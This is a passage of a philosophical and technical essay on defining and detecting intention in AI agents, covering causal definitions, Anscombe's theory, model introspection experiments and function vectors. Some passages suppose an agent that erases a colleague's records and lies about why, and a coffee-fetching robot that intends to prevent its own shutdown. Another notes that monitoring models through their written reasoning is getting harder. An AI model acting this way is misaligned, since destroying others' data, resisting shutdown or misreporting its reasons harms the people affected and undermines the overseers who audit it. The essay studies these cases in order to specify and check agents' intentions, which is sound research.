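Suppose the agent in versions A and B doesn't care about the records, and a job finished on time is worth 10 to it. In version C, the job is worth 6 and the loss of the records is worth 4. Resetting subtracts 1 from the total in every version, and the only alternative is to wait.

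| What the agent does | What is guaranteed | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Nothing | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Waits | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | Job on time | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Waits | Records lost | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Waits | Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In version A, guaranteeing that the job gets finished makes waiting worth 10, more than the 9 for resetting. Guaranteeing only the loss leaves it worth 0. Guaranteeing both also makes it worth 10, but the job is enough by itself. The loss therefore isn't in any smallest set, and the agent intends only to finish the job.

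In version B, guaranteeing the loss also gets the job done, which makes waiting worth 10, so the agent intends the loss as a means. It also intends to finish the job, because guaranteeing the job has the same effect.

Version C was the disputed one because the agent might have reset the machine for the job alone. With these numbers it would have, since the job is worth 6 and the reset subtracts only 1. But guaranteeing either outcome by itself would not make waiting better than resetting. Guaranteeing both would, since waiting would then be worth 10 against 9, so the agent intends both. If the job had been worth 9.5 and the loss 0.5, guaranteeing the job alone would have made waiting worth 9.5 against 9, and the agent would not have intended the loss. In general, when the job alone justifies the reset, the agent intends the loss only if the loss is worth more to it than the reset subtracts.

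This rule fits the idea that an intention has to make a difference to the choice, but it has the odd consequence that the cost of a reset can affect whether the agent intends the loss. If a reset in version C cost 5 instead of 1, the agent would still reset the machine, for a gain of 5. Guaranteeing the job would then make waiting worth 6, more than resetting, so under the rule the agent would no longer intend the loss, although it wanted the records gone as much as before.

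Combining B and C causes a more serious problem. Suppose the disk is full, as in B, and the agent also wants the records gone, as in C. Guaranteeing the loss also guarantees that the job finishes, so waiting is worth 10. Guaranteeing only the job makes waiting worth 6, which is not enough. The loss is therefore the only smallest set, and by the definition the agent does not intend to finish the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with a student who studies to get good grades, which she values for themselves and which will also get her a job. The definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, so they add a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she enjoys about the grades from what the grades lead to. This repair works, but somebody has to notice that it is needed, because a program that applied the definition to the original variables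 would report the wrong intention without any sign of an error.

The definition also leaves out side effects that most people would find appalling. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gives a legal example in which the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths have some negative value k. If the payout were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 101 and the bombing 100 + k, so the owner would go shopping, and the payout therefore counts as intended. If the deaths were guaranteed instead, shopping would be worth 1 + k and the bombing still 100 + k, so the owner would still plant the bomb, and the deaths don't count as intended.

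English law can still treat the deaths as murder, because the owner knew they were virtually certain if the bomb exploded. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent, which covers any side effect whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, given either the action or its success. The second condition is needed for a bomb with a 1.5% chance of going off, since the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the owner gets the money.

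### Choosing what to compare the choice with

When an agent has more than two options, its intention can depend on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Any programme has an overhead of 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a net value of 8, and another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a net value of 6. Daniel chooses the first, and it seems obvious that he intends to support both schools and clinics.

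Suppose the reference set contains the other programme as well as doing nothing. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the other programme would give Daniel 5 schools and 5 clinics, worth 9, and he would switch. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, it would give him 2 schools and 4 clinics, worth 5, and he would not switch. By the definition, he intends to support the schools but not the clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, that option would be worth 5 with the schools guaranteed and 4 with the clinics guaranteed. It would match the 9 he gets from his choice only if both were guaranteed, so he intends both.

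Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with a default, often doing nothing, and sometimes also with what society considers the right thing to do. In their example, someone can either save George or save Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, and chooses to save George. Compared with doing nothing, this person intends only to save George. If the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, the person also intends to keep the shoes from being ruined.

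A similar comparison would help the colleague in version A. Suppose the model has a separate variable for effort, and the agent could have copied the records before the reset, which would have raised the effort from 1 to 3. Copying first would have been worth 7. If the effort were guaranteed to be 1 either way, copying first would have been worth 9, the same as the plain reset. So saving effort was the agent's reason for choosing the plain reset over copying first. It still didn't intend to lose the records, but the colleague would probably want to know why it didn't copy them.

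The reference set must also leave out any option that is at least as good as the one the agent chose. The recommender system described earlier earns as much by showing what the user likes as by showing addictive material. If these two policies are compared, the alternative is already as good with no outcomes guaranteed, so the smallest set is empty and the recommender counts as intending nothing. Finding what it intended requires comparing the addictive policy with a worse one, such as always showing comedy to a user who may prefer drama.

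These choices are not arbitrary, and different comparisons can answer different questions. But a specification that contains only the rule "the agent must not intend to destroy records" is incomplete, because it must also include the reference set.

### Random settings

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation goes wrong and the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends to bring about a particular value only if it considers that value possible and expects no other possible value to be better. They acknowledge that this fits uncertain outcomes poorly. Under their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, though it would be more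 natural to say the buyer hopes to win it. The buyer would probably be happy with a smaller prize too.

Ward and colleagues find two faults in this condition. Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and the recommender can't influence when this happens. Because this outcome earns the recommender more than any other, the 2018 definition implies that the recommender intends the user to fall asleep. The definition also implies that the recommender doesn't intend an awake user to watch, although it chose its policy to achieve this.

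Their own definition avoids both results by considering what happens in each setting, which is their term for a context. It applies to an agent's whole policy, and the SCIM in which they state it is a causal model that also marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They call the definition subjective because the model represents the agent's beliefs. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e by following policy π if three conditions hold:

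1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has a set of settings in which its value will be fixed. W is the collection of these sets. For every variable in O, the set contains e.
2. For some policy π′ in the reference set REF(π), E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU(Y_π|W)].
3. No smaller choice of Y, or of the sets in W, satisfies condition 2.

E_π is the expected value if the agent follows π, and ΣU is the sum of its utility variables. Y_π|W means that each variable in Y takes its value under π in the settings listed for it and follows its usual equation in all others. Condition 2 is therefore the same comparison as before, except that one can guarantee an outcome in only some settings.

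Nothing in the running case has been random so far, so this definition gives the same results as the earlier one. Suppose instead that in version A there is an even chance that the machine will speed up by itself and the job will finish on time whatever the agent does. Resetting is still worth 9, but waiting is now worth 5. Guaranteeing that the job finishes on time only in the setting where the machine stays slow raises the value of waiting to 10, more than resetting is worth. The agent therefore intentionally causes the job to finish on time in that setting, but not in the one where the machine speeds up by itself.

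*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses this definition to keep accidental misleading from counting as deception, and reduces it to the question of whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed. The question works for versions A and B but fails for C. The agent in C would still have reset the machine for the sake of the job if the loss of the records had been guaranteed, so the answer is no, although the agent intends the loss under the full definition. The paper also applies the test to a system's design, counting an outcome as intended if it is the reason for the system's architecture. This identifies what the designers intended, which may differ from what the system intends.

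Judging intention separately in each setting can also give unnatural answers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. Suppose Suzy thinks there is an even chance that Billy is ready. In the setting where he is, the bottle breaks whatever she does. Under the definition of Ward and colleagues, she doesn't intentionally cause it to break in that setting, even though her rock hits it. The 2018 definition gives the more natural answer that she intends to break the bottle. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a well-known textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to find a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and researchers have yet to agree on one.

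### Causes and paths

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only those outcomes that it believes its decision causes. The proof relies on the requirement that the sets be as small as possible. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so the setting is removed. This is why the recommender can't intend the user to fall asleep. It also explains the result in Suzy's case, because the proof shows that the outcome would have been different under the alternative. Many accounts of causation, including Halpern's, don't require this difference, and count Suzy's throw as a cause even when Billy is ready.

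They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram of the causal model contains a path from the agent's decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. The path follows arrows drawn from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The decision therefore has to affect the outcome, and the outcome has to affect the agent's utility, either directly or through other variables.

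In version A, an arrow runs from the reset to the records, but none runs from the records to the agent's utility. One can therefore rule out an intention to erase the records without knowing any of the numbers. In version B, a path runs from the reset to the records, then to the job, and then to utility. In version C, an arrow runs directly from the records to utility.

A path shows only that an intention is possible. For any diagram with such a path, Ward and colleagues can construct equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome, but under other equations it may not. One example is the agent for which the loss was worth only 0.5. Another is a more considerate agent in version A, for which losing the records is worth −2 and resetting is therefore worth 7. The path exists because the records affect this agent's utility. But guaranteeing their loss makes waiting worth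 −2, which is less than resetting, while guaranteeing the job makes waiting worth 10, which is more. The agent therefore intends only to finish the job. An agent that wants the records gone can have the same diagram as one that regrets losing them.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same path condition to identify instrumental control incentives. Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects one variable without changing the decision's other effects. If this choice would matter to its expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. The considerate agent has one on the records, because a reset that spared them would be worth 9 instead of 7, but it didn't reset the machine in order to lose them. Having this kind of incentive is therefore not enough for an intention, which depends on why the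 agent chose its policy.

The link matters for AI safety because many researchers worry about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them. It therefore intends to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody gave it a desire to stay on. Engineers who know how a system's environment works can use the path condition to look for possible instrumental goals before they build the system. Everitt and colleagues point out that the condition doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

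### Louis and the climber

A definition of intention must also account for agents that bring about what they want by accident, as Louis did when he ran over a pedestrian who turned out to be his uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separately define an intended action as one the agent performed when it had at least one alternative and expected none to be better. Louis would have preferred to miss the pedestrian, whom he thought extremely unlikely to be his uncle, so he didn't intend to run him over. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion because, in the causal model that represents Louis's beliefs, hitting the pedestrian has no effect on the uncle.

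Both solutions depend on Louis's mistake. Suppose instead that he recognises his uncle in the road, and the sight unnerves him so much that he loses control and hits him. He believes that hitting the man will kill his uncle, and he prefers that to missing him. The death is still an accident, even though his beliefs and preferences are those of a deliberate killer.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber in much the same position. The climber is roped to a companion who has lost his footing, and knows that he can save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that he had no alternative at that moment, so letting go was not an intended action. They are right, but their formulas don't produce this verdict. Whoever builds the model has to decide beforehand that the climber had only one option, on the grounds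 that he had lost control of his hands.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, draws a more radical conclusion from cases like this. Many philosophers hold that an action is intentional if the right beliefs and desires cause it, and have tried to say which causal routes count. Di Nucci argues that they should abandon this approach and start from the idea that acting means being in control of what one does. The causal definitions discussed here don't include control. They assume a decision variable that the agent sets, and so treat whatever happened as the agent's choice.

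An AI agent could be in the same position as Davidson's climber. Suppose it calculates that a reset would be best, and the calculation overloads the machine and makes it restart. The agent wanted a reset and its reasoning caused one, but it never gave the command. Engineers have an advantage over Davidson here, because they could check a log and see that no command was given. The log would not help if the overload had instead garbled the agent's output into a reset command, because it would then contain a command.

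### What the definitions assume

Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. As noted earlier, the definition still doesn't cover an agent that abandons one policy for another.

The definitions also take the variables as given. If the model of version B has no variable for the records, it can't be used to show that the agent intends to erase them. Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how fine-grained the variables are. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) proposes that an agent can intend only what its own decision problem distinguishes. For Louis, the relevant variables would then be the ones that figured in his planning. This restriction is sensible, but an engineer who adopts it has to know which questions an AI system was trying to settle when it acted.

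Applying the definitions takes a lot of computing when there are many outcomes. With 30 outcome variables, there are more than a billion sets of variables that one could guarantee. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect that few outcomes matter to an agent in practice, which would make the problem manageable. If no set needs more than three variables, only 4,525 sets remain. The definition of Ward and colleagues also requires choosing the settings in which to fix each variable.

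The view also makes a more basic assumption, that the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose the agent in version A could have asked a colleague to pause another job, which would have been worth 9.5, but chose the reset by mistake. If the reference set includes asking, that option is already better than the reset even when no outcome is guaranteed. The smallest set is then empty again, so on this view the agent intends nothing, although it was plainly trying to finish the job. Leaving the overlooked option out of the reference set solves this, but requires already knowing that the agent made a mistake.

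Identifying an agent's intended outcomes this way requires knowing its utility function, even if the agent always chooses the best option. Ashton objects that the 2018 definition requires utilities even for situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. Version B has a similar requirement, since it needs a value for finishing the job on time if the disk were still full. That value is easy to find if an engineer wrote "10 points for finishing by six" into the program, but much harder if the preferences come from training and nobody wrote them down.

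The agent's beliefs raise the same difficulty. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers learning systems that have no model of what their actions lead to. Training makes such a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward, so one could say that it wants the reward and acts as if it believed the action would bring it. But the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the system doesn't know whether the result is possible in its current situation. The subjective definition needs a causal model that represents the agent's beliefs, which an engineer would have to supply for such a system. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, which replaces the agent's beliefs and utilities with observations of how it responds when outcomes are fixed. If the system can talk, one could also ask it why it acted.

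## The view that an intention is the agent's own answer to the question why

People usually find out what someone intended by asking. Anscombe built a theory of intention on this practice. According to the philosopher Rachael Wiseman, the theory grew out of ethical and political disputes she was involved in at the time, including one over Oxford University's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* mentions one defence of Truman, that he killed nobody and merely signed a piece of paper. Anscombe wanted to explain how someone who signs a paper can also be killing people intentionally.

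Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009) separates this sense from two others. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, the answer to "Why?" may be evidence, such as a sign. If the lights go out, the answer is a cause, such as a blown fuse. But if someone walks out of a lecture because he needs coffee, the answer is his reason for leaving.

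Causes and reasons can be hard to tell apart, because both can be past events. The teaching page *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, reprints a passage in which someone knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump. The face is only a cause. Someone who kills a man because "he killed my father" also mentions an earlier event, but gives it as a reason. According to Anscombe, the difference is that revenge involves seeing the earlier event as a harm, and jumping at a face does not.

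The question "why?" doesn't apply if the agent was unaware of doing the thing, or learned of it only by observing it. It also doesn't apply to a knee reflex, because the patient has to observe what caused the leg to move. It does apply when the answer is "for no particular reason", so someone can doodle intentionally. But Anscombe argues that if nobody ever had any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

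Whether the question applies also depends on how one describes the action. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but it is intentional only under the first description. Similarly, if the agent in the running case didn't know whose files were on the disk, it could explain why it was resetting the machine, but the question "Why are you destroying your colleague's records?" would not apply.

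### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's full pump example, the people in the house are leaders of a murderous regime. Someone else has poisoned the water source and told the man at the pump about it, explaining that better people will govern if the leaders die. As the man works, his arm casts a face-like shadow on some rocks, and the pump clicks out a rhythm.

Asked why he is moving his arm, the man says he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is refilling the supply, and asked why he is doing that, he says he is poisoning the household. Each answer redescribes what he is already doing. Each description depends on the one before it but not on the one after. He refills the supply by pumping, but he would still be pumping if the water leaked away before it reached the house.

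For Anscombe, the last of these descriptions gives the intention with which he does the rest. If asked why he is poisoning these people, he will say that he wants better people to govern. That lies in the future, so his answer gives a further aim and no longer describes what he is doing now. The line between what he is doing and his further aim isn't sharp. Anscombe asks when exactly the man poisons the household, given that all he does at the pump is move his arm.

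The shadow and the rhythm have no place in this order if the man hasn't noticed them. Nor do the muscles contracting in his arm. An observer could list all these facts without learning which of them mattered to him. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone planning the poisoning would go through the same descriptions in reverse, from the end to the means. For Anscombe, the order is in what the man does, and the questions make it explicit. She does not suppose that he rehearses this reasoning in his head.

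She also holds that we can say someone does one thing in order to achieve another only if the agent treats "but if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If the man learned that the pipe no longer led to the house and kept pumping without objecting, he could no longer say that he was pumping to poison the people inside.

The table shows how truthful agents might answer in the three versions of the running case.

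| Question | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are you resetting the machine? | To speed it up | To clear the disk | To speed it up and get rid of the records |
| Why do you want that? | To finish the job | To make room for the job and finish it | To finish the job, and because I want the records gone |
| Why are you erasing the records? | I know the reset does that, but it isn't why I'm doing it | To free space | Because I want them gone |

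Version C is again the difficult one. Under the causal definition, the verdict depended on how much the agent valued losing the records compared with avoiding a reset. Here it depends on the true answer to why the agent reset the machine. An agent might be glad to see the records go and still truthfully say that it was resetting the machine only for the job, in which case it did not intend to lose them. This seems closer to how people judge one another than a comparison of values, but it is useful only if one can trust the agent's answer.

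### What a specification would need

A specification in this style would have to express what the agent intends as a description, not as the sets of possible histories or values of variables used in the logics and causal models discussed earlier. Suppose the agent knows that the colleague's records are the only files on the disk more than a year old. In every history it considers possible, deleting the old files and deleting the colleague's records are the same event. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, either both are goals or neither is, and a causal model with one variable for the files can't separate them. But the agent may be deleting the files because they are old and not because they are the colleague's. An auditor would want to know which, since an agent that targets old files will behave differently next month from one that targets this colleague.

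The descriptions also need an order. For version B, one could write it like this, with each arrow meaning "in order to":

send the command → reset the machine → erase the records → free disk space → finish the job

In version A, "speed up the machine" would replace the third and fourth steps. The causal definition implies that the agent in B intends both the erasure and the finished job, but an engineer has to work out from the equations which is the means to the other. On Anscombe's view, that order is part of what the agent intends. An engineer can use her condition to check each arrow. For example, if the agent accepts that erasing the records won't free any space, it should give up erasing them for that purpose.

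The hardest part to specify is the connection between what the agent knows about its action and the action itself. Anscombe illustrates it with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man buys margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, and changing his list won't correct it, while the detective's mistake is in what he wrote.

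An AI agent could have both kinds of list, a plan and a log. Suppose it plans to reset machine 4 but resets machine 5. If the log entry is "reset machine 4", someone should correct the log. The plan doesn't need correcting, because the agent's mistake was resetting the wrong machine. A second program that read the log and wrote a convincing explanation of the reset would still be in the detective's position, even if its explanations were always right.

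Anscombe calls the shopper's kind of knowledge practical knowledge. Her other example is someone who directs a building project entirely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. If everyone carries out the orders, the director knows what is happening because the orders make it happen. People know what they are intentionally doing in the same way, without observing themselves. A specification would therefore have to require that whatever the agent draws on to answer "Why?" also guides what it does.

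### The argument against building intention out of causes

Anscombe did not think one could explain this connection by adding up beliefs, desires and the movements they cause. Schwenkler's *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* illustrates why with Vashti, who is cracking an egg because she is making a soufflé. When an axe fells a tree, the blow and the fall are separate events, and one produces the other. But cracking the egg is a step in making the soufflé, not a separate event that the making produces. Vashti's knowledge of her action gives it this structure, much as meaning turns marks on paper into a word. Philosophers call this a formal cause, as opposed to the kind that sets something in motion.

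Anscombe also argues that no extra feature present at the time of an action makes it intentional. As Speaks reconstructs the argument, any such feature inside the agent would be only accidentally connected to the descriptions under which the act is intentional. For instance, the state of the pumping man's muscles and nerves could be the same whether or not the pipe led to the house. A thought such as "I hereby intend to be honest" would not make the act intentional either, since someone could say that to themselves as a joke.

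Speaks replies that the argument works only against features one can describe without mentioning the agent's aim. If a wave is intentional because an intention to greet someone caused it in the right way, the connection between the feature and the description no longer looks accidental. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't explain "in the right way", which was the difficulty with Davidson's climber. It also assumes an intention that already has content, so it doesn't show how to build one from simpler parts. An engineer who found a physical state that always preceded resets would face the same problem, because the state could correspond to "speeding up the machine" or to "clearing the disk".

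Anscombe's own criterion also has problems as a definition. Someone who falls over from dizziness may know without observation that they are falling and why, but they aren't falling intentionally. People who deceive themselves can act intentionally without knowing their real reasons. Speaks also suspects that the criterion gets the order of explanation backwards. Someone walking to the refrigerator knows what they are doing without looking because they are doing it intentionally, not the reverse. If so, the ability to answer "Why?" is a sign of intention that a good theory should explain, and a specification can't treat the two as the same thing.

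### Whether intending requires belief or knowledge

If people know what they are intentionally doing, and knowing something means believing it, then acting intentionally involves a belief about what one is doing. The main argument for extending this claim to all intention is that it shows what the three forms of intention have in common. Someone who acts with a further intention has a belief about why they are acting, and someone who intends to act later has a belief about what they will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters also think this explains why intentions must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, since beliefs must be consistent anyway.

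The main argument against this view is that people sometimes seem to intend something without believing that they are doing it or will do it. Davidson describes a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He doesn't know whether all ten are coming through, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. One reply is that he is already engaged in making ten copies, even if he will need a second attempt, and he knows that he is. This reply works less well for intentions about the future. Someone who knows how forgetful they are may intend to post some bills on the way to work without believing that they will.

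The philosopher Paul Grice raised a different objection. People normally need evidence before they believe something, but they form intentions without collecting evidence that they will succeed. If intending includes believing, then deciding to do something looks like "licensed wishful thinking". Defenders answer that a decision is itself evidence, provided the person knows their decisions are usually effective. Critics compare this to deciding to believe one can leap a chasm because the belief will help one across.

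Some philosophers accept practical knowledge but reject part of the traditional account of it. Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* proposes that practical knowledge involves intention in the way ordinary knowledge involves belief. Schwenkler accepts that people can be wrong about what they are intentionally doing and sometimes have to look to find out. On his account, the knowledge is practical because it guides the action. Anscombe also allowed some role for looking. Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* quotes her comparison with writing, in which the eyes are only an aid.

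Schwenkler's version suits AI agents best. An agent on a shared machine learns whether a command worked by reading the output, so a rule against relying on observation would exclude most of what it does. Requiring the agent to believe it will succeed would conflict with Ashton's point that an agent can directly intend a result it thinks improbable. If the agent gives a reset only a 30% chance of saving a job, it may still be resetting the machine in order to save the job. The specification should therefore require the agent to represent what it is trying to do and to use that representation to guide its actions, without requiring it to expect success.

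### Asking a language model

A language model will readily say why it did something, but it may be inferring the reason from the transcript, as anyone else could, or repeating the kind of explanation that people give in its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on that state, does not come from reading the model's earlier outputs, and draws on an internal representation of the state itself. The researchers could test the last condition only indirectly.

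To know what the right answer was, they created the state themselves. They recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to talk about a given word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and used the remainder as the pattern for that word. They then told the model that they might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't be inferring the answer from its own text, and then identify the word.

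Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 randomly chosen words, with the injection at the best strength and in the best part of the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice a thought. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. But when the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers suggested awareness of the injected thought in just 2 of 50 trials.

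These results show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, though it usually doesn't. They don't yet show practical knowledge. Anscombe thought it useless to explain intention by introspection, and a model that notices a thought inside itself is observing its own state, much as a detective observes someone else.

Another experiment is more relevant because it concerns something the model apparently did. The researchers asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, but wrote the reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If they had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

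So in judging whether a word was its own, the model relied partly on its state before the word appeared, much as someone might check a purchase against their shopping list. But that judgment could be wrong. The injection arguably gave the model an intention to say "bread", but the researchers had written the word in, so the intention didn't produce it. The model also invented explanations of why bread had come to mind. It was therefore least reliable about why it acted, the question that matters most to Anscombe.

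Other studies give mixed results on whether models can report their reasons. The Anthropic paper describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Laine and colleagues asked models to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and the models did only slightly better than chance. A model that can report a stable preference may still be unable to explain a particular decision.

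Written reasoning looks like better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because a model produces it before acting and can use it to plan. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models are now commonly used to monitor other language models by reading their actions, their written reasoning or both. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. An agent may also have reasons for a reset that it never writes down.

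### Sincere answers, true answers and answers that make the intention

An answer is sincere if the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone. Suppose the agent in version B says that it reset the machine to speed it up. It may be lying to hide what it did to the records, or it may be sincere but wrong, if it composed the explanation afterwards from a log that didn't mention the full disk. Training a model to be honest would help prevent the lie but wouldn't by itself correct the mistake.

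A true answer can also reveal little about the agent. If training had taught a model to explain every reset by saying that the machine was slow, it would give that answer in version A, where it is true, and in version B, where it is false. The Anthropic researchers make a similar point about a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models. It may say so because of its training, without examining anything inside itself. To rule this out, one has to check that the answer would have changed if the reason had been different.

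On Anscombe's account, the answer must express the knowledge that guides the act. Suppose an agent that is going to reset a machine writes "erase the records to free space" in its plan and then works from the plan. If someone shows it that the space is already free, it removes the step and leaves the machine alone. The line is then part of what makes the reset an attempt to free space, just as a shopping list is part of what makes a trip to the shops an attempt to buy butter. If the agent would have reset the machine whatever the plan said, the line only commented on the act and did not guide it.

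Even then, the agent can't choose its intention just by writing something down. Anscombe, who was interested in intention partly because of the doctrine of double effect, ridiculed the idea that a bomber could make civilian deaths accidental by directing his thoughts to another aim. The agent in version B could likewise write "I intend only to finish the job" above every command. It would still be erasing the records to free the space, because it would have no reason to reset the machine if doing so didn't erase them.

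The agent's answer is therefore a claim that someone has to check against whatever guided the act. If a program works from an explicit plan, checking the answer against that plan may be enough. In a language model, the act may be guided by a state inside the network that the model's output never describes, and finding that state is a task for interpretability research.

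## The view that an intention is an internal representation that directs behaviour

An agent's written plan may describe its behaviour without guiding it, in which case something else must guide it. The usual candidate, and the orthodox view in philosophy, is a state inside the agent. In *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, Shepherd (2017) says that such a state starts a bodily action, then sustains and guides it until it is complete.

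Beliefs are also internal states, but a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas an intention is supposed to make the world match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. In Anscombe's example, an intention is like a shopper's list, and a belief is like the list a detective makes of what the shopper buys.

*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the orthodox view. It proposes that someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing at it in a particular way, and that the two cases share no inner state. Even if that is right, a language model's actions have causes inside the network, and engineers can look for one that functions as an intention without first deciding what to call it.

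The philosopher Iwan Williams examines whether language models have internal representations that function like intentions in a preprint called "Intention-like representations in language models?" According to the abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, language models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

### Williams's five marks

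Williams compares states in language models with five marks of human intentions, which come largely from Bratman. He explains them in a 2026 interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*

1. *Directive function.* The state has the job of changing the world to fit its content.
2. *Distality.* An intention can concern something moments away, such as clicking one's fingers, or decades away, such as retiring.
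3. *Abstraction.* A dancer may intend an exact series of movements, but someone who intends to get a well-paid job has left open which job, and when and how to get it.
4. *Commitment.* An intention settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
5. *Planning.* An intention leads the agent to look for means and to rule out conflicting options, as with Bratman's flight home.

The marks depend on one another. An abstract intention leaves out details, so it requires planning, and planning requires some commitment to an end. A state can also have a mark to a greater or lesser degree, so Williams doesn't expect a yes-or-no answer to whether it is an intention. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, uses "intention" much more loosely, for the rich internal state that a model reduces to a single sequence of words. In that sense, every output has an intention behind it, even a mistyped command,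 whereas a model's states could lack all of Williams's marks.

### Function vectors

Williams's first candidate comes from experiments by Eric Todd and colleagues on how models pick up a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually answer "dirty" without being told to give opposites. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Todd and colleagues found that some of these heads are responsible for the task.

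Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, explain how to find them. Researchers first run the model on normal examples and record the average output of each head. They then scramble the examples, so that the prompt reads "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →" and no longer shows a pattern. Finally, they replace one head's output with its recorded average and see how much more likely the right answer becomes:

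CIE(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the scrambled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average on normal examples, and f(…)[y] is the probability the model gives to the right answer y. CIE stands for "causal indirect effect". The researchers average the CIE over many prompts, choose the heads with the highest averages, and add up their outputs to get a function vector.

If researchers give the model just the word "common", with no examples, and add the function vector for opposites to its internal activity, it answers "rare". Other vectors make it translate words into Spanish or name a country's capital. A function vector therefore works somewhat like an intention, since activating it makes the model carry out the task. Its content also seems abstract, because "give the opposite" doesn't specify any particular word. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional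 and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report evidence that both of Williams's candidates can be distal, concerning results at least ten tokens away. Todd and colleagues weren't studying how function vectors constrain one another, so their work reveals little about planning.

The claim about abstraction needs qualifying. Opiełka and colleagues extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and synonyms, in four language models. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. If a vector represented only "give the opposite", it should have been much the same in every format. Within one type of question, the vectors were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.90 in one large model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But between open-ended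 and multiple-choice questions, the similarity of vectors for the same relation was close to 0.

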